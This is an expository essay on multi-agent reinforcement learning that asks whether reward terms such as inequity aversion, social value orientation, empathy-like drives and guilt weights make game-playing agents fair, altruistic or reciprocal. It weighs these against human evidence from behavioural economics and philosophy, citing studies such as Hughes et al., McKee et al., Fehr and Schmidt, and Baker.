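A training ablation kept the inequity terms but delivered them to the agents later. In Cleanup, the delayed penalty for being ahead no longer helped. In Harvest, the agents did not develop effective policing when the penalty for being behind came too late.

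The delayed signal still compared the same agents by the same formula, so adding a concern for equality to the reward wasn't enough to produce cooperation. The signal also had to arrive soon after the actions it was meant to encourage or discourage.

What the signal responds to matters as well as its timing. Both terms gave immediate feedback in both games, yet aversion to being behind did nothing for cooperation in Cleanup, and aversion to being ahead did little in Harvest. These results count against the conclusion that fairness is irrelevant and any well-timed signal would do. The signal has to reward something that helps the group in that particular game, such as making apples for others or driving rivals away from a sparse patch.

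A signal could give agents useful feedback without comparing them. Hughes and colleagues don't report a control in which agents are rewarded directly for cleaning, or penalized for picking the last apples in a patch, with the same timing. If such agents cooperated just as well, comparison with others would be one convenient way among several to provide that feedback.

The ablation also doesn't show what the successful agents learned, although the experiment explains how they came to cooperate. A delay makes almost any reward harder to learn from, including one that designers intend as concern for others. Agents that received the signal on time may have learned a general tendency to even out rewards, or just a habit of cleaning the river when it is dirty.

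### Giving apples away

A simpler set of experiments, in the paper's supplement, comes closer to testing for such a tendency. Hughes and colleagues built three games modeled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

| Game | Who can press | What the button does | Cost to the presser |
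|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | The left agent, which starts with all the apples | Moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the other room | Those apples |
| Give apples | The left agent, which starts with twice as many | Adds apples to the other room | No apples |
| Take apples | The right agent, which starts with half as many | Removes all remaining apples from the other room | No apples |

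A selfish agent has no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the agents trained on environment reward alone behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in the Dictate and Give games. Agents averse to being behind pressed it in the Take game, where pressing left the other agent with less and gained them nothing.

The Dictate result is the paper's best evidence of regard for others. An agent that presses in the Dictate game can only lose environment reward, whereas an agent that removes waste in Cleanup may end up with more apples itself. Its partner in Dictate can't return the favor or punish it, and there is no shared resource to maintain. The baseline is also clear, since the agent would have eaten the apples if it hadn't pressed. Pressing in Dictate is therefore behavioral altruism by the definition used earlier. An agent that presses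 in the Give game loses no apples, so pressing there is more like giving away something one can't use.

The giving still increased the agent's subjective reward. Under the original formula, a person gives money away only if β is above 0.5, so an agent with β = 0.05 would keep everything. With fading totals, β/(1 − γλ) has to be above 0.5 instead, and for this agent it equals 1 when γλ = 0.95. An agent that stays ahead then gains nothing overall from eating another apple, because the later penalties cancel the reward. If its partner eats the apple, the agent's penalties shrink by 1 point in total, so the training signal favors giving at these settings.

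The disposition may still be real, since an agent trained on reward need not be pursuing reward. But the designers chose it, so the result can't be evidence that concern for others emerges from self-interested learning. Hughes and colleagues don't report whether an agent trained in Cleanup would press the button in the Dictate game without further training. Pressing it would be better evidence of a general disposition than success in a game where the agent received the inequity terms as it learned.

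It is also unclear whether the agents' giving depends on the partner's welfare or only on the size of the gap. One could test this by adding a second button that destroys the agent's remaining apples. An agent that wants its partner to eat would have no reason to press it. If the transfer button were disabled, an agent that only avoids being ahead might destroy its apples, provided β/(1 − γλ) is above 1. The Take game already shows that aversion to being behind can lead an agent to destroy apples to narrow the gap.

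### Does the formula describe people?

If people are inequity averse in the way the formula describes, agents trained on it might at least be a useful model of human fairness. The case that people are inequity averse began with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In experiments from many countries, most proposers offer 40% to 50% and hardly any offer less than 20%. Responders often reject low offers, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

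By the formula, accepting a share s below one half gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), so the responder rejects any share below

α/(1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1/3 rejects offers below 20%. With α = 5, the value in the agent experiments, the threshold is 45%.

The formula also explains why the same people can look selfish in other settings. In one experiment, nine proposers competed to make a single responder the best offer. In all four countries tested, the responder was getting practically everything within about six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt proved that inequity-averse players would reach the same outcome, whatever their values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, so each may as well try to win. A selfish-looking outcome is therefore weak evidence that the players don't care about fairness.

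### The dispute over the evidence

Fehr and Schmidt also proposed how α and β might be distributed in the population. For instance, 30% of people would have α = 0 and 10% would have α = 4. They chose a distribution that fitted the ultimatum game and argued that it largely fitted other games too.

The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked attacked this step. Shaked had already objected, in *On the explanatory value of inequity aversion theory*, that the theory has enough free parameters to predict anything from competitive to cooperative outcomes. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the theory as a case study of where the field should tighten its methods. They also complained that Fehr and Schmidt changed the parameters when they had new data to explain. Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behavior by social norms that people bring into the laboratory. In their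 account, the framing of an experiment triggers these norms, which last only if they are close to an equilibrium of the game.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to estimate a unique distribution and had called their own test "rather crude". In all three later papers, they replaced the original four types of people with the same two, selfish (60%) and inequity averse (40%), because the new games were too tedious to solve with four. They also argued that an appeal to norms can explain any result after the fact unless it specifies which norm applies when.

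The critics were right that the ultimatum game can't establish the distribution. In Fehr and Schmidt's own solution, every proposer with a β above 0.5 offers an equal split, so no number of offers can show whether such a proposer's β is 0.6 or 0.9. Responders' decisions depend on their α and give no information about their β. But the proof about competing proposers holds for every distribution, so this objection doesn't affect it.

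Despite the tone of their exchange, the two sides agreed on some points. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that social preferences and social norms are real and that economists had neglected them for too long. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that inequity aversion doesn't fully explain how people regard others, and acknowledged that in one of the later experiments their model had predicted individual behavior less well than average behavior.

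### What later measurements found

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. The average was 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β, both clearly above zero. But about 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, which means no aversion to being behind. In the studies that estimated both parameters, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, although the theory assumes that α is never smaller than β.

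The agents' α of 5 is more than ten times the human average for α, while their β of 0.05 is less than a sixth of the human average for β. The fading totals multiply both penalties, which makes a direct comparison misleading but doesn't change the ratio between them. When agents have both penalties, their α is 100 times their β, compared with about 1.4 times for the human averages. Hughes and colleagues chose these values because they produced cooperation, and the experiments don't link them to people.

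The share of people who are inequity averse depends on who is studied. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, review studies that classify people by their choices between equal and unequal splits. In five student samples, 7% to 12% disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. In four surveys of broader populations in Denmark, Germany and the United States, the share ranged from 23% to 68%. Many of the others were altruists, who value another person's payoff even when that person is already ahead. The formula describes a sizeable group of people but not everyone who cares about others.

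### Punishing without closing the gap

The formula is weakest at explaining punishment, which the Harvest result relies on. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) had people play a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma once, then let them pay to reduce each other's earnings. In one condition, each token spent took at least 2.5 tokens from the target. In the other, it took exactly 1, so punishing left the gap between punisher and target unchanged. An inequity-averse player has no reason to punish in the second condition.

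Even when punishment couldn't narrow the payoff gap, 28 of the 47 cooperators (60%) punished defectors, compared with 68% when it could. They also spent about two and a half times as much on punishment as in the other condition. About 40% of defectors punished other defectors when this could put them further ahead, but only 1 of 46 punished anyone when it couldn't. Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators punish mainly to retaliate, that is, to harm people who acted unfairly.

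One could run the same test in Harvest by changing the beam to take 1 point each from its user and its target. An agent trained on the formula would gain nothing from firing, since it would stay just as far behind its target and fall further behind everyone else, but many people would fire anyway. The original punishing agent and a human punisher may both protect the apples, but the human seems to respond to what the other player did, while the agent's formula depends only on how much the other player has.

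The same gap appears when people judge who deserves what. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which two people each invested money at randomly assigned rates of return, and one of them then divided the proceeds. The researchers estimated that 44% of participants thought an equal split was fair regardless of what each person had invested, 38% thought shares should follow the amounts invested, and 18% thought each person should keep what their investment had produced, including any gains from luck.

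More than half of these participants would presumably see a difference between a co-player that cleaned the river all episode and one that stood idle. But if both have eaten 5 apples at the same times, an agent trained on the formula receives the same penalty for being ahead of either one.

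## Is an agent altruistic if its reward includes other agents' outcomes?

An inequity-averse agent responds to gaps between its own reward and others' rewards. Designers can also reward an agent directly when its co-players do well. Suppose they add the co-players' average reward to an agent's own in the game Cleanup, and the agent learns to clean while the others eat. A skeptic can object that this agent is still selfish because it cleans only to raise its own subjective reward.

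### Whose desire, and for what?

People have long made the same argument about each other. Psychological egoism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own well-being, and one argument for it is that we all act on our own desires, so we always seek our own satisfaction. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, replies that the premise is a tautology. My motives are always mine, but a motive is selfish only if it aims at my own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism points out that if acting on one's own desires were enough to make an act selfish, a soldier who sacrifices himself for others would be as selfish as one who acts to avoid being blown up, since both do what they most want.

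Another argument is that people help because helping makes them feel better. Feinberg retells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to rescue some piglets from a swamp, then calls the rescue selfish: "I did it to get peace of mind, don't you see?" But Feinberg argues that the rescue could give Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about the pigs. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, had earlier distinguished the general desire for one's own happiness from particular desires for external things in a sermon. In Butler's terms, Lincoln had a particular desire for the pigs to be safe, and satisfying it gave him peace of mind.

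An unselfish motive may still be unkind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of someone who wants an enemy's destruction for its own sake. An agent whose reward rises when its co-players lose apples is another example.

The reply also works against the skeptic's inference about the Cleanup agent. The agent's subjective reward belongs to it, but it doesn't follow that the agent seeks its own benefit. Nor does it follow that the agent is altruistic, because the formula describes the signal that trained the agent, and the agent's motive, if it has one, may be different. Feinberg's argument infers an earlier concern from Lincoln's satisfaction, but that inference fails for the agent because designers can make its reward rise when others eat even if it had no prior concern for them.

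### Formulas for concern

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compare several formulas. Let x_i be an agent's fading total of recent rewards, as in the inequity-aversion experiments, and x̄ the average of its co-players' totals. The simplest formula adds the others' average:

u_i = r_i + α x̄

Another uses social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. An angle φ sets the balance:

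u_i = r_i + α (cos φ · x_i + sin φ · x̄)

At φ = 0° the added term contains only the agent's own outcomes, and at 90° only the others'. At 45° both weights are 0.71, but in a group of five, an apple eaten by one co-player counts for only a quarter as much in this term as one the agent eats, because the term uses the average of the four co-players' outcomes.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, brought social value orientation to these games with a different formula. Each agent has a target angle θ\* and loses reward when the actual division of rewards differs from it:

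u_i = r_i − w |θ\* − θ|, where θ = arctan(r̄ / r_i)

Here r̄ is the co-players' average reward. An agent with 2 points whose co-players average 6 observes an angle of about 72°, and so does an agent with 20 points whose co-players average 60. The added term therefore depends on how the group divides its rewards and doesn't increase when everyone does better.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. They called agents with a 90° target altruistic. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same:

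| Target angles in the population | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

At 45°, the agents' reward already depended on others' outcomes, but they produced almost nothing in Cleanup. At 90°, they produced much more and shared it very unequally. Even when every agent is rewarded for the apples others eat, some agents have to eat them. Most of these agents did the cleaning that benefited the group, while a few specialized in eating apples. McKee and colleagues describe those few as taking on the "burden" of being selfish. The eaters and the cleaners had the same reward formula, so calling the eaters selfish and the cleaners altruistic would only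 describe their roles.

In a mixed population, Cleanup agents with higher target angles removed more waste and were more likely to go to the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch. These differences show that the added term influenced what the agents learned, but the researchers tested the agents in the same games used for training.

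### Estimating how others are doing

All these formulas need the co-players' rewards, which the game's software normally supplies. People can't read each other's rewards directly, so Mohamed and colleagues asked whether agents could judge others' outcomes from their own experience.

Each agent trains a small network f to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same network to a co-player's experience:

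r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o′_j)

An agent that has eaten apples learns that eating one gives a reward of 1. When a co-player eats an apple, the agent estimates that the co-player also received 1. Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference, and compare it to understanding people by imagining oneself in their place. During training, each agent receives its co-players' observations and actions but not their rewards. After training, it acts only on its own observations. The estimates therefore help shape the policy, but the trained policy may not involve any judgment of how others are doing.

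The researchers used the estimates in two ways. In the first, they put the estimates in the reward formula, sometimes with a look-ahead that also estimates what a co-player is about to earn. In the second, they left the agent's reward unchanged and used the estimates to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action. Training can then strengthen an action because a co-player did well afterward, even though the agent's reward contains only its own outcomes. A reader who checks only the reward formula would miss this social part of the training.

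In the game Escape Room, five agents each choose to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and each agent standing at it gets 10 points. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Agents trained on their own rewards never learned to pull.

Suppose two agents are already pulling and two are at the door. The fifth agent loses 1 point by pulling, but raises its co-players' average by 20/4 = 5. If its reward includes that average with α = 1, it gains 4 points in that step. Agents given the true average reached the optimum. Agents that used estimated averages to adjust their training scored 15.7 on average, and agents with estimated inequity aversion and the look-ahead reached 17.

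In every group that escaped, however, the same agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then added a record of each agent's estimated past returns and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead. This spread the losses among the agents, but total reward fell by about a quarter because they failed to coordinate who pulled each time. With five agents, exactly three pulled at the first step in 18% of episodes, as often as if each had decided independently.

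### Who ends up with nothing?

The other two games were Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven. Here are the group's average total reward and the reward of its poorest agent:

| What training used | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Others' true average, in the reward | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
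| Others' estimated average, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Estimated inequity aversion with look-ahead, in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Clean Up, adding the others' true average gave a high total but left one agent with no apples. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. As in the experiment by McKee and colleagues, all the agents had the same benevolent formula. This formula gave the agent with no apples subjective reward for the apples the others ate, even though its behavior makes it look like the most altruistic agent in the group.

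The agents with estimated inequity aversion each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They did better than agents that compared true rewards, which produced 964. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a comparison of true rewards counts only what agents have already eaten, so a cleaner seems to be doing badly even when it will soon have plenty to eat. The look-ahead corrects for this. But when agents could see only part of the map, the same look-ahead made cooperation collapse, even though their estimates of others' rewards remained accurate.

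As a control in Commons Harvest, the researchers rescaled each agent's own reward and gave it no information about others. These agents produced 302 in total, more than agents trained on their ordinary reward, and the poorest received 31, more than in any other condition. They also scored highest on Nash welfare, which increases with both total production and equality. Rescaling a selfish reward can therefore produce a good result for the group.

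Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the others. A self-referenced agent can't detect the difference, because it values a co-player's apple as if it had eaten the apple itself. If agents cared about their co-players' welfare, they might leave more of the cleaning to those who gained less from eating. No group clearly did this, including those that received the true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the rest and earned about twice the reward.

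The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly. When the social term was the others' average, their poorest agent earned 101 points, compared with 1 when agents received the true rewards. But the experiment can't show whether judging others by one's own values is harmful, because the agents that could see the difference didn't act on it either. Information can therefore be present in the reward without clearly affecting the policy.

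### Another agent's distress

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated having information about another agent's need from having a reason to meet it. They based their simplest game on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and food restores it.

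The Possessor has a "drive" D, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Its reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next. In some conditions, the researchers added half of the Partner's drive:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its energy stays high. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming low on energy, an average loss of 0.29. With the added term, passing reduces D by 1.47, so the Possessor gains overall. Without that term, the Possessor only takes on the risk by passing, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry.

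The results matched this arithmetic. Possessors rarely passed food when their reward depended only on their own drive, even if they could observe the Partner's energy. With the added term they passed it often, and those that could also observe the Partner were more selective, passing it more when the Partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man call observing the Partner's state "cognitive empathy" and adding its drive "affective empathy". Affective empathy changes the drive from which the designers calculate reward, but not the Possessor's own energy.

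In a later version, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's state from an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on the Partner's energy. It learned to decode its own expressions and applied the same decoder to the Partner's. In a game where the Possessor had to carry the food across a grid, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor only observed the Partner's expressions or decoded state, and more than 2,100 when it also had the added drive. Pairs with the added drive still lasted more than 1,100 steps when the decoder was random and untrained, so the Possessor could learn to help without accurately reading the Partner's state.

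Yoshida and Man begin by observing that other people's suffering distresses us and makes us want to help. Batson tested whether people help in order to end that distress. He made it easy for some students to stop watching another student receive shocks, and those with reason to feel empathy tended to help anyway.

Researchers could give the Possessor a similar escape. Suppose it could close a shutter that hid the Partner's expression and removed the Partner's estimated drive from D. Closing the shutter would reduce D as much as passing food, and would leave the Possessor with no further reason to feed the Partner. New agents trained with the shutter should therefore learn to close it. But if the game calculated D from the Partner's actual energy, as it did in the first experiments, hiding the expression would not reduce D, and the Possessor would still be rewarded for feeding the Partner.

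Both versions of the reward can produce the same feeding, but only one favors looking away. An agent that has already finished training is harder to test. It wouldn't know what the shutter did, so it might keep feeding the Partner out of habit. Lincoln's case is also harder to test, because he expected to keep worrying about the pigs after the coach drove on.

### Designed and evolved preferences

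In all these experiments, researchers built concern for others into training, whereas Wang and colleagues let it evolve. They gave agents a small neural network that converted every player's recent rewards into an additional reward. Agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning, while selection and random changes slowly altered the weights of the reward networks.

When each agent had its own reward network and played with randomly chosen partners, selection favored networks that helped the individual agent. These networks mostly became selfish, and the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without them. Two changes produced cooperation:

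- **Matching similar agents.** The researchers grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, which in Cleanup meant how long they had spent cleaning. An agent that cleaned more could expect partners that also cleaned. Matching had no effect without the reward networks.
- **Sharing a reward network.** All five players used the same reward network, and selection favored networks whose groups earned more in total. Selection on policies still depended on each agent's own earnings. This worked even with random partners, and the agents did about as well as those with hand-designed inequity aversion.

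The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. Wang and colleagues concluded that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find it rewarding when others received rewards. In Harvest, the networks developed two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from taking too many apples.

Papers often describe cooperation as "emergent", but what emerged differs between these studies:

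| Study | What researchers supplied | What training or selection produced |
|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues | A target division of rewards | Cleaning, restraint and specialized roles |
| Mohamed and colleagues | A social preference and access to others' experience | Estimates of others' rewards, and cooperation |
| Yoshida and Man | A share of the partner's drive | Passing food, sometimes selectively |
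| Wang and colleagues | Others' rewards as inputs, and matching or group selection | The preference itself, and cooperation |

Only Wang and colleagues can say that a preference emerged, and that result depended on how they set up selection. With shared networks, they selected directly for the group's success. With matching, a cooperative agent got better partners, so concern for others could increase its own earnings. Neither result shows that such concern arises whenever self-interested agents evolve together, and the experiment with random partners is evidence against that.

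An evolved preference isn't automatically more genuine than a designed one. Feinberg's argument applies here too, because where a motive came from doesn't determine what it aims at.

### Does a guilt label add evidence?

Researchers can also base an agent's preferences on measurements of people. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) used data from a brain-imaging experiment in which 40 participants chose between a safe payoff and a lottery. Sometimes a participant chose for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

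Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad outcome when they had caused it themselves than when the partner had. They used the difference, 1.118, as a "guilt weight" for two agents that took turns choosing between similar options. If an agent chose the lottery, it lost reward equal to

w × max(0, lottery's average payoff − partner's payoff)

The agents were closest to human behavior when they used the estimated weight:

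| Weight, w | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

Mehta and Shah call the weight "neurally calibrated", but they calculated it from the happiness ratings, without brain data. An earlier analysis had linked the same contrast to the left anterior insula, a brain region. We may learn something about guilt in people from that link, but the agents have nothing corresponding to it.

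The estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 7.39. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16, and the data are compatible with no guilt (p = 0.44). The value of 1.118 also depends on the rating scale. It measures points of happiness per bad outcome, but the agents' formula multiplies it by a shortfall in payoff. If participants had given the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, the weight would have been 0.11, and the agents would probably have chosen the safe option much less often.

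The close match in the table is therefore weak evidence that the agents have anything like human guilt. The share of safe choices rose with the weight, so some weight was likely to produce a share close to the human figure, and Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. People may also choose a safe payoff because they dislike risk, without thinking of their partner. The agents' penalty does depend on who made the choice, as guilt should, but only because the designers applied it to the agent that chose.

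## When does conditional cooperation count as reciprocity or trust?

A reciprocal agent helps co-players that have helped it, whereas the social preferences in the last section reward an agent when its co-players do well, regardless of how they have behaved. In people, reciprocity often goes with gratitude or a sense of obligation, but returning favors can also be the best policy for an agent that maximizes only its own reward.

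### Why a selfish player returns favors

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose a selfish player meets a tit-for-tat partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator and −2 for cooperating with a defector. After every round there is a 90% chance of another. The player's expected total depends on its plan:

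| Plan | Payoffs by round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 |
| Always defect | 4, 0, 0, 0, … | 4 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 4, −2, 4, −2, … | (4 − 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 11.6 |

Cooperating is the best of these plans whenever the chance of another round is above one half. Two players who care only about their own payoffs can therefore both play tit-for-tat and cooperate throughout.

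A partner doesn't have to copy every move to make cooperation pay. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, define a player's degree of reciprocity as

r = p − q

where p is its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and q its chance of cooperating after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while always cooperating and always defecting both have r = 0. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. In a game that goes on indefinitely, each extra act of cooperation costs c and brings back br on average, so it pays if r is above c/b. The payoffs above correspond to c = 2 and b = 4, which puts the threshold at one half. (With a 90% chance of another round, it rises to about 0.56.)

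Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each of which repeatedly adjusted its p and q in the direction that most increased its average payoff against the population. The learners ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same speed, but when their speeds varied they ended up with generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases the learners first stopped forgiving defections. But where speeds varied, the slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point, and there were enough of them to make cooperation profitable for the rest. The learners in that population became reciprocal without having social preferences or looking ahead.

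### Partners who may or may not be friends

Two agents that learn together from scratch often settle on mutual defection, because neither meets a partner that reliably returns cooperation. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) tried to make agents pay attention to their partners by leaving them unsure whether a partner was a friend.

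During training, agents shared rewards much as in Willis and colleagues' experiments. In a two-player game, an agent's subjective reward was w times its own reward plus 1 − w times its partner's, but w changed at random between episodes.

In Baker's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given above, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. Cooperating therefore increases the agent's subjective reward whenever w is below 2/3, whatever the partner does. Under Baker's sampling rule, this holds for a given agent in about three out of eight episodes. The agents share no reward in half of the episodes.

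Each agent saw only a noisy reading of the sharing weights and a number for how noisy it was. An agent with a very noisy reading could still learn something about its partner by watching it play.

Baker then tested the agents in the original game, with no sharing and no noise. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected, while those trained with random sharing cooperated with copies of themselves.

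### A test with fixed partners

The copies might have been cooperating unconditionally, so Baker had the trained agents play ten rounds against a program that always defects and ten against one that always cooperates, and counted how many more times they defected against the defector. Some familiar strategies would score as follows:

| Strategy | Defections against the defector | Defections against the cooperator | Difference |
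|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Baker's agents defected more against the defector, so they weren't cooperating naively. This is much better evidence of reciprocity than a high total reward.

The test can't show whether an agent responds to its partner's move or to its own payoff, because in a two-player matrix game the payoff reveals the move. The score for win-stay, lose-shift illustrates this limit, since an agent can follow that strategy without observing its partner, as aspiration learners do.

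The program that always cooperates also tests for self-interest. Over ten rounds, an agent could earn 40 points by always defecting against it, but only 20 by always cooperating. An agent with a large difference score must have passed up most of those extra 20 points. It may not have known that the program would keep cooperating after a defection, since the agent could learn this only by defecting. It may also have kept a habit of cooperating from training, where a partner's payoff often counted toward its own reward.

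For one comparison, Baker used a lenient standard, labeling a policy reciprocal if it defected against the defector at least one more time than against the cooperator. An agent that barely met this standard might cooperate with a constant defector in nine rounds out of ten. The defector would earn 36 points, compared with 20 for cooperating, so a selfish partner would have no reason to cooperate with such an agent. Even by this standard, agents trained with nearly equal sharing and exact readings never became reciprocal.

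### Which ingredients mattered?

Training ablations showed that it wasn't enough to add noise. The two agents also had to know different things:

| Training condition | With copies | With fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise levels, separate readings | Cooperated | Clearly reciprocal |
| Same noise level, separate readings | Cooperated | Less reciprocal, often cooperating with the defector |
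| Same noise level, same readings | Defected | Never reciprocal |

If both agents have the same reading, each can probably use it to predict what the other will do, so it has less need to watch the other. Reciprocity was also much more stable because, in the standard set-up, each agent had a 10% chance in every episode of being replaced by an earlier version of itself.

The agents learned to reciprocate under shared rewards and kept doing so when the sharing stopped. The test shows that reciprocity carries over to a selfish game, where it increases an agent's reward if the partner also reciprocates, but not that selfish learners would have acquired it.

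Baker also trained agents this way in Cleanup and Harvest. The agents reached high total rewards with or without noise in the readings, so random sharing was enough to produce this result. Without a test against fixed partners, there is no evidence that the agents in these two games were reciprocating.

In another game, Oasis, three agents competed for food that could keep only two alive. Agents trained with uncertain sharing often formed a pair and kept the third away from the food, so what might be called loyalty to a partner also meant starving another agent. One agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

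### Reputation

Baker looked for indirect reciprocity in groups of three agents. Two agents played each round while the third watched how they treated each other.

In the Hold Out test, the agent under study only watched until the last step, when it played against a program that had always defected or always cooperated. Agents trained with uncertain sharing defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained on their own rewards, or with exact readings, never learned to do this.

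The result rules out win-stay, lose-shift, because the agent had received no payoffs from the program. But the agent may have reacted to how much defection it had seen, without tracking who was responsible. When the program defected, the other player probably did too.

The Prior Rapport test required the agent to tell individuals apart. The agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent play against one that always defected, and finally played against both. It cooperated more with its earlier partner than with the defector, up to 60% more in some runs, but Baker describes it as far from perfect. Agents learned to distinguish the two only if they had trained with noisy readings and had often met old versions of their co-players.

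The test may also be harder than it looks, because the agent could see its earlier partner defect in retaliation while it watches. An agent that only counts defections would count this one against the partner, so to perform well, the agent must also consider whom a defection was aimed at.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learner in a population that already judged behavior this way. At each step, a donor decided how much to give a recipient, who then publicly rated the donor. In one version, each pair met only once in each role, so a gift could benefit the donor mainly through reputation. The learner built a model of the others from their public behavior and used it to calculate how each gift would affect its rating and, in turn, what others would later give it.

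The learner learned to give different amounts to different recipients and reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, while standard algorithms learned to give everyone the same amount. Since the researchers added nothing to the learner's payoffs, this is self-interested indirect reciprocity. The learner was also adapting to an existing custom, because the researchers had fixed the population's rules in advance.

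### Cooperation through extortion

Agents that never share rewards can still learn to cooperate when they are uncertain about their partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), each learner played half of its episodes of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against another learner and half against a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The learner had to work out which kind of partner it faced from how that partner played. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if the researchers identified the partner at the start or left out the programs.

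To find out why, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages. Learners that trained against the varied programs became good at recognizing a partner's strategy and switching to the best reply within an episode, which made them open to extortion. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of one of these learners learned to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share of the rewards. When two of these extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other toward more cooperation until both cooperated.

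The stages of training suggest that each agent cooperated because its partner had made defecting unprofitable. Someone who saw only the end of training might say that the two agents trust each other.

### Rewarded for matching

Another way to get reciprocity is to pay for it. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learned from the environment reward alone. "Imitators" also received a term that penalized any difference between their own niceness and an innovator's:

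−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

In some experiments the researchers chose the measure of niceness N, such as how much waste an agent had recently removed in Cleanup. In others the imitator learned the measure by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions changed the imitator's own future reward. Both versions gave older actions less weight, so an imitator could forgive.

If the innovator's niceness is 2 and the imitator's is 5, the imitator loses 9 points before scaling, the same as if the numbers were reversed. The formula rewards the imitator for matching the innovator and penalizes it as much for being nicer as for being less nice. An imitator paired with an innovator that doesn't clean therefore has an incentive to stop cleaning.

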